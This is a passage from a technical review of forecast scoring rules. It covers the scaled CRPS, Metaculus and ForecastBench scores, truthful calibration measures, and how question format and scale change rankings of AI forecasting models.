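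Log scores also give some justification for equal weights. If two systems treat the questions as independent, the difference between their total log scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the whole record of outcomes. An equally weighted total therefore measures which system better predicted the whole record, but it doesn't settle whether the city should care equally about every outcome. The log score also has the drawbacks described earlier, including the need for a density and the lack of credit for near misses.

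### The scaled CRPS

Bolin and Wallin wanted a score that could be computed from samples, like the CRPS, but didn't give more weight to more uncertain quantities. Written as a loss, their scaled CRPS is

SCRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|

As before, X and X′ are independent draws from the stated distribution. The first term divides the distance from the outcome by the stated spread. On its own it would reward exaggerating the spread, so the second term penalizes a larger spread.

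The two terms balance exactly at the honest report. Let d be the average distance between two draws from the stated distribution, and d* the same average for the forecaster's belief. Because the CRPS is proper, the expected distance between a draw from the stated distribution and the outcome is at least ½(d + d*). The expected score is therefore at least

½ + d*/(2d) + ½ ln d

This expression is lowest when d = d*, where it equals 1 + ½ ln d*, the value an honest report achieves. The scaled CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with finite means. Changing units shifts every forecaster's score by the same amount, as with the log score.

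Bolin and Wallin wanted scores to have a property they call local scale invariance. If a forecaster misstates the centre or width of its belief by a small amount proportional to the true standard deviation, a locally scale invariant score gives the same penalty however large that standard deviation is. The next table uses one of their examples, with two normal quantities whose standard deviations are 0.1 and 1, to show the expected penalty for stating double the true standard deviation (own calculations).

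| Score | True standard deviation 0.1 | True standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.009 | 0.092 |
| Scaled CRPS | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Log density score | 0.318 | 0.318 |

An average CRPS would mostly reflect the second quantity, even though both are in the same unit. Dividing by a constant wouldn't help if the uncertainty varies from one forecast to the next. Bolin and Wallin tested this on 500 simulated series of 600 observations with changing volatility. For each score, they counted how often the true model beat one with the wrong standard deviation. The scaled CRPS and the log score did almost equally well, and the CRPS did considerably worse.

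They considered requiring full scale invariance, which would give an honest forecast the same expected score however uncertain it was. They rejected this because such a score would have to ignore how precise forecasts are.

The scaled CRPS can't score an AI system's single best guesses. If a model gives the same answer ten times, the estimated spread is zero and the formula is undefined. The score also works poorly for yes-or-no questions. If the outcomes are coded 0 and 1, a system that gives 1% to an event that happens loses 48, compared with 4.6 under the log score (own calculation). An evaluator would probably use the scaled CRPS only for numeric questions, and would still have to choose how to weight the other question types.

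Outliers also remain a problem because the loss grows in proportion to the size of a miss, as it does under the CRPS. Bolin and Wallin describe a robust CRPS that caps each distance in the CRPS formula at a value c. The resulting score is proper and never exceeds c, whereas capping the finished score can reward dishonest reports. But the cap is in the same unit as the quantity being forecast, and it reduces the influence of forecasts whose uncertainty is large relative to c.

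### Metaculus's Baseline and Peer scores

Metaculus combines yes-or-no, multiple-choice and continuous questions on its leaderboards. Its Baseline score compares a forecast's log score with that of a uniform forecast, which gives every answer the same probability. The uniform forecast gets zero, and a perfect forecast on a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question gets 100. Metaculus scaled the continuous version so that average scores on yes-or-no and continuous questions would roughly match.

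The platform keeps scores finite by limiting forecasts. On a scale where the question's range has length 1, it adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every continuous forecast and caps the density at about 35. If the outcome falls outside the range, the platform scores the probability placed beyond that end of the range as a yes-or-no forecast. The density floor, like the floor on probabilities discussed earlier, very slightly weakens the incentive to forecast honestly.

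The published extremes fit 100(1 + log₂ p) for yes-or-no questions and roughly 50 ln f for continuous ones, where p is the probability given to the outcome and f is the density at the outcome. The last row of the table uses these formulas to show how many points each type of question gives for improving the log score by 1, which means multiplying the probability of the outcome by about 2.7 (own calculations). The averages cover all questions resolved by November 2023.

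| | Yes-or-no | Eight options | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible score | +99.9 | +99.9 | +183 |
| Worst possible score | −897 | −232 | −230 |
| Average score | +13 | no data | +13 |
| Points per unit of log score | 144 | 48 | about 50 |

The averages match, but only because yes-or-no questions are given almost three times the weight they would have under the log score alone. The extremes still differ widely. A forecaster who says 99.9% and is wrong loses 897 points, as much as they would earn on 69 average questions.

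If the question writer doubles the range, the same forecast in metres gets about 35 more points for the same outcome (own calculation). Everyone who answers gains equally, but the Baseline leaderboard adds up scores across questions, so people who answer questions with wide ranges have an advantage. Adding up scores also rewards answering more questions. When Metaculus announced the system, a reader asked whether someone could collect endless points by copying the community's forecast. The company agreed that this would earn a high total, and said that hiding the community forecast for a period reduced the problem.

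The Peer score instead averages the differences between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. This again subtracts a baseline, so the score remains proper as long as the other forecasters don't react to the report. The subtraction also cancels out units and ranges. The published extremes of ±691 for yes-or-no questions and ±408 for continuous ones imply 100 and 50 points per unit of log score (own calculation). Yes-or-no questions therefore have twice the weight of continuous ones under the Peer score, but almost three times under the Baseline score. Both scores are reasonable, but the same forecasts could produce different rankings under each.

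### Pooling question types in a contest between bots and professionals

Metaculus pools question types when it compares AI forecasting bots with professional human forecasters. In spring 2026, a team of ten bots and a team of ten professionals answered the same 99 questions, of which 63 were yes-or-no, 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice. Metaculus gave every question a weight of 1. For an event that happened, the bots' score was

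100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

so positive scores favoured the bots. Their average over all the questions was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. By question type, Metaculus reports averages of −2.51 for yes-or-no, +3.47 for numeric and −5.02 for multiple-choice, and warns that the samples are small.

Because the sign of the average difference varies by question type, the overall result depends on how the types are weighted. If numeric questions had counted two to three times as much, the bots would have come out slightly ahead (own calculation from the averages). Counting only wins would have put the professionals clearly ahead, since they did better on 64% of the questions, but it would have ignored that many of the bots' wins were larger. The summer contest was even closer, with an average of −0.26, far from statistically significant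 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gaps are too small for either contest to show which team is better, and different weights could easily change the apparent winner.

On numeric questions, some bot makers placed spikes of density on whole numbers when the answer had to be a count, such as monthly aircraft deliveries. Human forecasters, who had to enter their forecasts by hand, could not easily do the same. When Metaculus discovered this, it switched the affected questions to scoring probabilities of whole numbers instead of densities. It also rejected numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so bots avoided penalties for their worst answers. This weakens the assumption that forecasters can't choose which questions count.

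In the bot-only part of the tournament, Metaculus gave closely related questions less weight, since a single event can otherwise count several times. Without these weights, the top ten bots were the same, but eighth and tenth swapped places.

### The Brier Index

Some rescaling aims only to make scores easier to read. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, propose the Brier Index for ForecastBench:

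Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

On the index, a perfect forecaster gets 100%, one who always says 50% gets 50%, and one who is always certain and wrong gets 0%. When the index was introduced, expert human forecasters had a Brier score of 0.086, which converts to 70.6%, and the best AI systems had 0.103, which converts to 67.9%.

Kučinskas and colleagues originally argued that the index was strictly proper because it always rises when the Brier score falls. A reader objected that, for a single question, the square root of the Brier score, (p − y)², is the absolute error, which rewards rounding probabilities to 0 or 1. The institute accepted the correction.

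ForecastBench takes the square root after averaging, so on the same questions its index ranks forecasters exactly as the average Brier score does. Taking the root before averaging would make the index another form of average absolute error, which encourages exaggeration however many questions there are. Even with the root taken after averaging, a forecaster who wants to maximise the expected index has a slight reason to exaggerate, because the square root makes a gamble on a very low average loss more attractive. For a system that believes 70% on every question, the best report is 100% with one question, about 72% with ten independent questions and 70.2% with a hundred (own calculation). Most ForecastBench entrants answer hundreds of questions, so this incentive is negligible for them.

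The square root causes other difficulties when ForecastBench combines it with a baseline. Dominus found that, for market questions, the benchmark averages the differences from the market's Brier score, adds the market's average Brier score over the whole pool, and takes the square root. The human experts forecast only once, in July 2024, and their average difference from the market stayed at −0.0173. But their published index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026 because the market average rose by 37% as more questions resolved. Dominus recommends publishing the difference itself, which doesn't change when the pool changes.

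The square root can also change rankings when an evaluator averages indices from two groups of questions. Suppose system A has Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.16 on the two groups, and system B has 0.09 and 0.10. B has the better average Brier score (0.095 against 0.100), but A has the better average index (70.0 against 69.2, own calculation). Weighting the groups equally can also give individual questions very unequal weights. ForecastBench's overall score gives the experts' 57 resolved market questions the same total weight as their 521 questions generated from datasets, so each market question counts about nine times as much.

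Trends also depend on the scale. Kučinskas and colleagues drew a straight line through past AI results to estimate when AI would match the human experts. The line reached parity in March 2027 with the Brier score and in May 2027 with the index. The institute reported likely parity in July 2026, before either date.

### Weights from the decisions at stake

If the mathematics leaves the weights open, it seems natural to take them from the decisions that the forecasts serve. The earlier evacuation example shows how this could work. Multiply the losses in that example by V, the amount at stake. If the city's threshold for evacuating is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average loss is

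½ × V × Brier score

The CRPS is a Brier score added up over thresholds, so the same reasoning applies to wave heights. Suppose that for every metre of height there are decisions worth v dollars, such as whether to close a coastal road or raise a barrier. The average loss from all these decisions is ½ × v × CRPS.

With $100 million at stake in the evacuation and $10 million per metre in the other decisions, the honest forecasts have expected losses of $10.5 million and $5.6 million (own calculation). If the evaluator switches from metres to kilometres, the CRPS becomes 1,000 times smaller and the weight v becomes 1,000 times larger, so the total doesn't change.

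This approach can favour a score that someone seeking a neutral score would reject. Bolin and Wallin give the example of forecasting disease cases in counties of different sizes. A locally scale invariant score would give each person in a small county more weight than each person in a large one. If a health service cares equally about every case, it should prefer a score like the CRPS, which usually penalises errors in large counties more.

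The main difficulty is knowing the stakes. A city might estimate them for its own evacuation, but a public benchmark has no particular user, and two users of the same forecasts may need different weights. The stakes may also become clear only after the storm, but weighting forecasts by the damage that followed would make the score improper, so the evaluator has to estimate the stakes beforehand. Forecasts that guide important decisions are also the most likely to change the outcomes, as when a warning that homes will flood leads the city to protect them.

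Unequal stakes also make the evaluation noisier. Suppose one question has a weight of 100 and a hundred others each have a weight of 1. If the scores are independent and equally variable, the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of four questions (own calculation). An evaluator comparing two similar systems may learn more from equal weights, even if the city cares far more about the heavily weighted question. When the right weights are uncertain, the evaluator can publish the scores for each type of question separately and check whether the ranking stays the same under other reasonable weights.

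## Calibration error as a measure without units

A CRPS in metres and a Brier score are hard to add because they measure different things. Calibration seems to avoid this problem. "70% of the claims rated at 70% came true" and "90% of the 90% ranges contained the answer" are both statements about frequencies, and each means the same thing whether the questions are about storms, salaries or drug trials. It seems an evaluator could average calibration errors over every kind of question without choosing a scale.

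For probabilities, the usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups claims by their stated probability p and averages the gaps between stated and observed frequencies:

ECE = Σ (share of claims given probability p) × |p − share of those claims that came true|

The overconfident forecaster in the landfall example gave 40 storms a 90% chance of landfall and another 60 storms a 2% chance. In the first group, 60% made landfall, and in the second, 10% did. The forecaster's ECE is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.168, so the stated probabilities differed from the observed landfall rates by about 17 percentage points on average (own calculation). Systems that state very precise probabilities seldom repeat one, so evaluators usually group nearby values into bins. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns that the result is sensitive to the choice of bins.

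For ranges, the coverage error is the gap between the stated confidence level and the share of ranges that contained the outcome. FermiEval's 99% ranges contained about 65% of the answers, a coverage error of about 34 percentage points. A system's coverage can be right at one level and wrong at others, so *Prequential posteriors* (2025) takes the median gap over 100 levels. *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (2026) describes another check, which finds the percentile of the stated distribution at which each outcome fell. If the forecasts are calibrated, these percentiles fall evenly between 0 and 100.

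Calibration errors have no units, but they still aren't fully comparable across question types, because types with few questions tend to show larger errors. A system whose 90% ranges have exactly the right coverage in the long run should still expect a coverage error of 0.07 on ten questions and 0.024 on a hundred (own calculation).

Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) show in *Hierarchies of Calibration* that many definitions of calibration coincide for yes-or-no questions but differ for categorical and numeric ones. In one of their examples, a forecaster always gives three categories probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, while the true frequencies are 40%, 50% and 10%. The forecaster's top answer is right 40% of the time, as stated, even though the second category is the most common.

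### How always saying 50% beats an honest report

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which ECE rates an honest system worse than one that always says 50%. Each question's true probability is drawn at random from between 1/3 and 2/3, and the honest system knows and reports it. Almost every report is then unique, so each claim forms its own group, where the observed frequency is either 0 or 1 and differs from the report by at least 1/3. The system that always says 50% puts every claim in a single group, where about half come true, so its gap is close to zero.

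The table shows the expected results for 100 questions (own calculations).

| System | ECE without bins | ECE with ten equal bins | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.241 |
| Always 50% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.250 |
| Always 55% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.253 |

Binning shrinks the honest system's disadvantage but doesn't remove it. Even the system that always reports 55%, which is miscalibrated, has a lower ECE than the honest one. The Brier score ranks the three correctly.

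Hartline and colleagues prove that, under ECE and the other calibration measures then known, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the error, whatever the outcomes. For ECE, this is because merging groups of forecasts lets overestimates in one group cancel underestimates in another.

### Unlimited and impossible ranges

Coverage is even easier to game. Asked for 90% ranges for ten wind speeds, a system can answer "zero to infinity" nine times and "−2 to −1 metres per second" once. Exactly 90% of its ranges will contain the outcome, though none is informative. *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) describes a similar rule, which returns either every possible course of a conflict or none and is perfectly calibrated on average.

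Methods can drift towards this behaviour even if nobody designed them to cheat. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, call coverage alone "a meaningless metric". They tested methods that adjust their ranges after each outcome. On American Express share prices, one established method reached 95.6% coverage against a target of 95%, but at least 10% of its ranges were infinitely wide.

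Reporting the average width alongside coverage helps, but a system can game the pair as well. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, imagine two doctors who know that 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells a random three quarters of his patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 to 0". Both have 60% coverage, but Bob's ranges are shorter on average, at 3.75 years against 4. The interval score, where lower is better, favours Alice. If recovery times are spread evenly within each of the ranges 0 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 7 years, her expected score is 6.5 and Bob's is 8.6 (own calculation).

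A system can still game a check that covers every level at once. Suppose that, on question k of 100, it gives a probability of (k − 0.5)% to a wind speed of zero and the rest to 1,000 metres per second. Every real outcome falls between the two values, at percentile k − 0.5, so the percentiles are evenly spaced across the 100 questions and coverage is right at practically every level. The average CRPS would be about 333 metres per second, compared with 2.82 for the honest wind forecast described earlier (own calculation).

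### A truthful measure for yes-or-no claims

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls the missing property truthfulness. A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimises its expected error by reporting them. The definition also works with the forecaster's beliefs in place of the true probabilities, so truthfulness is propriety for a whole set of forecasts. A useful measure should also be complete, meaning that a calibrated forecaster's error shrinks to zero as forecasts accumulate, and sound, meaning that a miscalibrated forecaster's error does not. The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, because honest forecasts of fair coin flips score 0.25 however many there are. Haghtalab and colleagues found that existing calibration measures were complete and sound but far from truthful. Their new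 measure, which computes a calibration error on random subsets of the forecasts, is truthful up to a constant factor.

Hartline and colleagues achieved exact truthfulness with the averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB. It picks a random cut point c between 0 and 1 and splits the n claims into those with stated probabilities below c and the rest. Within each group, it adds up the differences p − y and squares the total. ATB is the sum of the two squares, divided by n² and averaged over all cut points:

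ATB = average over c of [(Σ(p − y) for p < c)² + (Σ(p − y) for p ≥ c)²] / n²

The important change is an omission. A standard squared calibration error divides each group's squared total by the size of the group, so a forecaster can reduce the effect of chance by merging its claims into one large group. ATB doesn't divide by group size. If the forecaster believes q and the outcomes are independent, their variances add up, and for any cut point

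expected error = (1/n²) × [sum over both groups of (Σ(p − q))² + Σq(1 − q)]

The last term covers all the claims and is the same however they are grouped. The first term is never negative and is zero for honest reports, so no other report can do better. In the example with 100 questions, the honest system's expected ATB is 0.00241, compared with 0.00250 for always reporting 50% and 0.00500 for always reporting 55% (own calculation).

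ATB is also complete and sound, and small changes in the forecasts change it only slightly, whereas ECE can jump when two identical forecasts become slightly different. The proof of truthfulness assumes yes-or-no questions with independent outcomes, and forecasts all submitted before any outcome is known. The independence assumption matters because benchmarks often contain related questions. Suppose exactly one of two candidates will win an election, and a system believes their chances are 60% and 40%. If it reports those beliefs, its expected ATB is 0.024, but if it reports 50% for both, its ATB is exactly zero because the two errors always cancel (own calculation).

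For a calibrated forecaster, the expected ATB is its expected Brier score divided by n. ATB therefore rewards informative forecasts as well as calibrated ones, and the honest system's expected error falls tenfold if the evaluator asks ten times as many questions. ATB values are comparable only between question sets of the same size.

### Questions with several possible answers

A language model facing a multiple-choice question often states only its best answer and a confidence. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that applying a truthful measure to the yes-or-no claim "my answer is correct" fails when there are three or more options, because the model's report determines which claim the evaluator checks.

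Suppose a system internally assigns four options probabilities of 50%, 25%, 25% and 0% on every question. If it reports these honestly, the resulting claim is true half the time, and the expected error is 0.5 × 0.5/n = 0.25/n. If it instead reports 25% for each option, and the tie-breaking rule picks one of the two options with an internal probability of 25%, the expected error falls to 0.25 × 0.75/n ≈ 0.19/n. A system that only has to state an answer and a confidence can get a perfect score by naming an option with an internal probability of 0% and reporting 0% confidence.

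Lu and colleagues fix this by adding the share of wrong top answers, divided by the number of questions, n. If the chosen answer has probability q and the system reports q as its confidence, each question now contributes q(1 − q) + (1 − q) = 1 − q² to the expected total before division by n². This falls as q rises, so the system does best by choosing its most likely answer and reporting its real confidence. The added term is never more than 1/n, so it approaches zero as n grows and leaves the measure complete and sound. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses a proper score of the same form for single questions.

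Lu and colleagues also prove truthfulness for measures that check the stated probability of every option, again assuming independent outcomes and forecasts submitted together. In tests on versions of a small image classifier, the rank correlation between ordinary ECE and the share of wrong answers was 0.97 with 2,000 bins and −0.28 with five, so the ranking depended on the number of bins. For the truthful measure that checks every option, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.88. For the corrected confidence measure, they were 0.998 and 0.27. All the classifiers had been recalibrated first, and Lu and colleagues warn that their ranking guarantees may not hold for language models whose later training has left them poorly calibrated.

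### Forecasts made one after another

A system that learns each outcome before making its next forecast has more ways to manipulate its ECE. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a series in which the first third of the outcomes are fair coin flips, the next third are certain to be 0 and the last third are certain to be 1. An honest forecaster says 50%, then 0%, then 100%, and its ECE is above zero unless exactly half of the flips come up 1. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the flips, but if too many come up 1, it keeps saying 50% for events that it knows will be 0 until exactly half of its 50% claims have come true, which brings its ECE to zero.

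Gokul and colleagues prove that no sequential measure can be truthful, complete and sound, even if the outcomes are independent. To see why, suppose n coin flips precede n events that are certain to happen, and every flip comes up 0. An honest forecaster's record looks badly miscalibrated, because none of the 50% claims came true. The forecaster can make the record look perfect by saying 50% about the certain events too. A measure that depends only on how often each probability came true, and that distinguishes calibrated records from miscalibrated ones, must give the dishonest record a better score. The full proof extends the argument to measures that also depend on the order of the forecasts.

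Such histories are extremely rare, so the incentive to misreport can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues construct a nearly truthful measure by ignoring calibration error below a threshold that allows for chance and adding the Brier score with a small weight. The measure is nearly truthful whether or not the outcomes are independent. With one choice of settings, and if their formulas already apply at these sizes, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most 1.44 times the lowest achievable for 10,000 forecasts and 1.001 times for 100,000 (own calculation). The thresholds would be 0.10 and 0.056, so the measure would ignore fairly large calibration errors.

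An evaluator can avoid the sequential problem by collecting all the forecasts before revealing any outcomes, or by asking each question in a fresh conversation with a model that has no access to earlier results. The problem is harder to avoid with an agent that has access to the news and updates its forecasts every day.

### Numeric and joint claims

Truthful measures only partly cover numeric and joint claims. Lu and colleagues' proof applies to any report of an expected value, which includes the probability that a quantity stays below a given threshold. An evaluator could therefore read the probabilities at a fixed list of thresholds from each stated distribution, compute ATB at each threshold and average the results. The average would be truthful because ATB is, just as the CRPS is proper because the Brier score is. But the choice of thresholds would determine which parts of the scale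 count most, so the evaluator would again face the weighting problem.

The theorem applies to a joint forecast with few possible outcomes if each combination of outcomes is treated as a category. For example, a forecast of power cuts in two towns has four categories. Lu and colleagues prove truthfulness for such forecasts, but they prove completeness and soundness only for measures that group forecasts by one number at a time.

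No published measure appears to be truthful for stated quantiles or ranges, which coverage error is meant to judge. The evaluator checks whether the outcome falls in a range that the system chose, so the system again influences which claim is checked. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (Hu, Schneider and Wu, 2026) defines a calibration error for quantiles using the pinball loss. For each value the forecaster stated, the error is how much lower the loss would have been on those questions if the forecaster had stated the best single value in hindsight. This measure has the same weakness as ECE. If every honest quantile is different, the best value in hindsight is the outcome itself, so the whole pinball loss counts as calibration error, while a forecaster who always states the same value may get an error close to zero. The measure also has the unit of the quantity being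 forecast.

### Finding errors and rewarding honesty

Calibration is best used to diagnose a system's errors, with a proper score used to reward honest reporting. A high interval score doesn't show whether a system's ranges were too narrow, too wide or in the wrong place. If its 90% ranges contain 75% of wind speeds and 90% of rainfall totals, the developer knows to look at the wind forecasts first and can use past errors to widen those ranges. The interval score on new questions then shows whether the change improved the forecasts overall.

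## How the question format changes the verdict on a model

Suppose a city asks two AI systems how many homes a storm will flood, and the answer turns out to be 100. System A gave a 90% probability to 100 homes and 10% to 10,000. System B gave 70% to 100 and 30% to 40. On the yes-or-no question "Will more than 50 homes flood?", A wins with a perfect Brier score of 0, while B gets 0.3² = 0.09. On the original numeric question, scored with the CRPS, B wins with 5.4 against A's 99 (own calculation).

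The CRPS adds up Brier scores over every threshold, so the reversal must come from thresholds other than 50. B loses 0.09 at each threshold between 40 and 100, which adds up to 0.09 × 60 = 5.4. A's mistake is at thresholds between 100 and 10,000, which the question about 50 homes doesn't test. A loses only 0.01 at each of these, but the range is 165 times as long as B's, so the loss adds up to 0.01 × 9,900 = 99.

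### When proper scores have to agree

Proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, as the earlier example of the landfall forecasters showed. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2020) gives conditions under which all suitable scores produce the same ranking. The forecasters must use correct models without estimation error, and their information must be nested, meaning that of any two forecasters, one knows everything the other knows.

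Even honest, calibrated forecasters can fail the last condition. Suppose half of all storms make landfall. One forecaster has weak evidence about every storm and always says 80% or 20%. Another has conclusive evidence about 30% of storms, for which it says 100% or 0%, and says 50% for the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated. The first gets the better Brier score (0.160 against 0.175), but the second gets the better log score (0.485 against 0.500, own calculation). Pic and colleagues note that, among calibrated forecasters, a proper score's ranking reflects how much information the forecasts carry. The two scores can disagree here because they measure information differently and neither forecaster knows everything the other does.

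Patton concludes that anyone who requests forecasts should specify the exact score in advance. Naming the quantity to forecast, such as a mean or a distribution, still leaves many proper scores to choose from.

### ForecastBench-Sim

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) creates matched questions in different formats from Freeciv, the strategy game that CivWorldBench also uses. Computer-controlled civilisations play to turn 60. A language model then reads a report of about 300 lines on their cities, money, technology and history, and forecasts the game at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. The benchmark gets the answers by continuing the game, without waiting for real-world events.

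A yes-or-no question might ask whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240, while the matching numeric question asks how many it will have. Models answer numeric questions with five quantiles, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numeric ones. Lee and colleagues divide each CRPS by a fixed range so they can average scores across cities, technologies and treasuries.

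Among nine models with complete results, GPT-5.1 had the best Brier score (0.220) and o3 the best CRPS (0.283). As forecasts reached further ahead, from turn 90 to turn 270, the average Brier score worsened only from 0.205 to 0.264, while the average CRPS worsened from 0.134 to 0.639. A forecast spread evenly over the fixed range would have a CRPS of at most 0.33 if the outcome fell inside it (own calculation). Unless many outcomes fell far outside the ranges, the models did worse than this at turn 270. They made almost no errors on questions about turn 60 itself, so misreading the reports doesn't explain the poor forecasts.

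### More capable models, better and worse

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger used these questions to test whether more capable models forecast better. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from standard benchmarks, and compared 28 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. A positive rank correlation below means that more capable models forecast better.

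Under the CRPS, the correlation between capability and performance was +0.67 at turn 90 and −0.42 at turn 270 (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02). On the matched yes-or-no questions, it was +0.45. A benchmark with only yes-or-no questions would have shown that more capable models do better, and one with only long-range numeric questions would have shown that they do worse.

To rule out the possibility that the models had handled the two kinds of question differently, Merrill and colleagues derived Brier scores from the numeric answers. They joined each model's five quantiles with straight lines, read off the probability that the outcome would exceed a threshold, and scored that probability. The threshold was the median of the actual outcomes for that quantity and turn. On the four quantities that often decline (treasury, territory, population and number of cities), the correlation was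 +0.50 for the derived Brier scores and −0.51 for the CRPS. Since both scores used the same answers, the scoring must have caused the difference.

Most of the deterioration came from the 90th percentile forecasts. On the same four quantities, the correlation between models' capability and their performance on these forecasts, measured by pinball loss, fell from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270. The correlation for the 10th percentile barely changed. More capable models followed growth trends more closely and extrapolated them further, so their 90th percentiles were far too high when a civilisation then declined. Such declines were common, with treasuries falling more than 40% below their peak in 91% of the games.

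The same percentiles look better when judged by coverage, the share of outcomes that fall below them. At turn 270, only 61% of outcomes fell below the models' stated 90th percentiles, but this share rose towards the correct 90% as capability increased (correlation +0.53). More capable models were therefore less likely to set the 90th percentile too low, but their overestimates were much larger. The penalty for each unit of overestimation is small at the 90th percentile, but there is no limit to how large the overestimate can be.

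Merrill and colleagues then looked for the cause using simulated and historical data. The table shows the correlation between capability and performance under the CRPS.

| Data | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics: exponential growth, then decline | −0.62 |
| Linear growth, then a temporary drop | +0.61 |
| Linear growth, then a permanent drop | +0.70 |
| US measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
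| US measles, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
| Recent US influenza | +0.14 (not significant) |
| US influenza, 1919–1951 | +0.22 (not significant, 7 models) |

In the simulated epidemics, models saw 60 days of growing, unlabeled case numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. After those 60 days, an intervention made cases fall. The more capable models kept their advantage on the linear series, which also fell suddenly. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the reversal in model ranking requires both accelerating growth and a break in the trend. The linear series show that a break isn't enough. The researchers didn't test accelerating growth without a break, so it is less certain that the break is necessary.

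The measles data cover 1,339 seasons in individual states between 1928 and 1962. They are the strongest real-world evidence because Merrill and colleagues did not select seasons by severity. Correlations were also negative for COVID-19 cases, US house prices and hyperinflation, but the researchers chose those episodes knowing that the trend had broken. The researchers had predicted that the reversal would depend on steep growth rather than on disease data as such. The influenza results fit that prediction, since even the most explosive flu epidemics overshot much less than the worst measles outbreaks.

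Most of these tests gave models numbers without saying what they described, but a real user would normally explain them. Naming the country and start date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Telling models that the measles data concerned a communicable disease changed the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the country and period made no difference for hyperinflation, although models identified the crisis 46 of 48 times when asked directly. The reversal is a real risk for long-range forecasts of fast-growing quantities, but its size depends heavily on the prompt.

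### How much depends on very large numbers

For measles, Merrill and colleagues also computed Brier scores at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the actual case counts. At 16 weeks, more capable models scored better at all nine, with correlations from +0.28 to +0.55. This pattern suggests that the CRPS penalty came mostly from thresholds above the 90th percentile, where few real outcomes fell, although rank correlations can't simply be added up. The researchers recommend using the CRPS, the log score or Brier scores at high thresholds, but on these data the thresholds would have to be higher than nearly every real outcome to reveal the problem.

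A minority of enormous overestimates probably drove the result. On average, 79% of measles outcomes at 16 weeks were above the models' stated 90th percentiles, so the models could have greatly overestimated only about a fifth of the outcomes. Yet at least three models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while some of the best scored about 400. In a separate test on simulated epidemics, the largest instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 had an average CRPS of about 4 × 10⁵⁴, although the simulated populations never exceeded a million.

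Taking logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before computing the CRPS limits the influence of such numbers. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend this as a complement to ordinary scoring because epidemics grow by multiplication. If a forecaster misjudges an epidemic's daily growth rate by 5 percentage points for 60 days, an overestimate produces an error 20 times as large as an underestimate on the ordinary scale, but the two errors are equal on the log scale (own calculation from their formula). In the flooded-homes example, the log scale reverses the result again, with A scoring 0.046 and B 0.082 (own calculation).

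Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models' COVID-19 forecasts for 32 European locations on a log scale. This penalised models less for missing the downturn after a peak and more for missing the start of a wave, and it changed their average rankings. The forecasts and observations must be log-transformed before the CRPS is calculated, because taking the logarithm of the finished CRPS makes the score improper. In their simulation, a similar mistake favoured overconfident models.

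Merrill and colleagues report that the reversal persists when they normalise the CRPS, with a correlation of −0.49 on the four quantities that often decline. But dividing by a constant doesn't make overestimates and underestimates by the same factor count equally. If the outcome is 100, a guess of 1,000 is still ten times as far away as a guess of 10. Merrill and colleagues do not report the main result with log-transformed forecasts or the scaled CRPS. They used logarithms only to compare CRPS values they had already computed in the Llama test, where the result held.

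They argue that the size of the overestimates is the failure a score should measure. That is reasonable if a health agency orders hospital beds or vaccine doses in proportion to the forecast, but less convincing if the agency mainly wants to know how fast an outbreak is growing. A log scale would give less weight to the wide range of values above the real outcomes and more to the thresholds where capable models did well, so it would probably weaken the reversal and might remove it. Rescoring the existing forecasts on a log scale would show whether it does.

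### Is there one belief behind the answers?

Comparing a model's answers across formats can also test whether they reflect the same belief. A set of probabilities is coherent if one probability distribution could produce them all. If a model gives a 70% chance of more than 50 flooded homes but a median of 30, its answers are incoherent, and at least one must be wrong whatever the outcome.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence by treating a model's probabilities as betting prices. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. By a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, one exists exactly when the prices are incoherent. The measure is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked:

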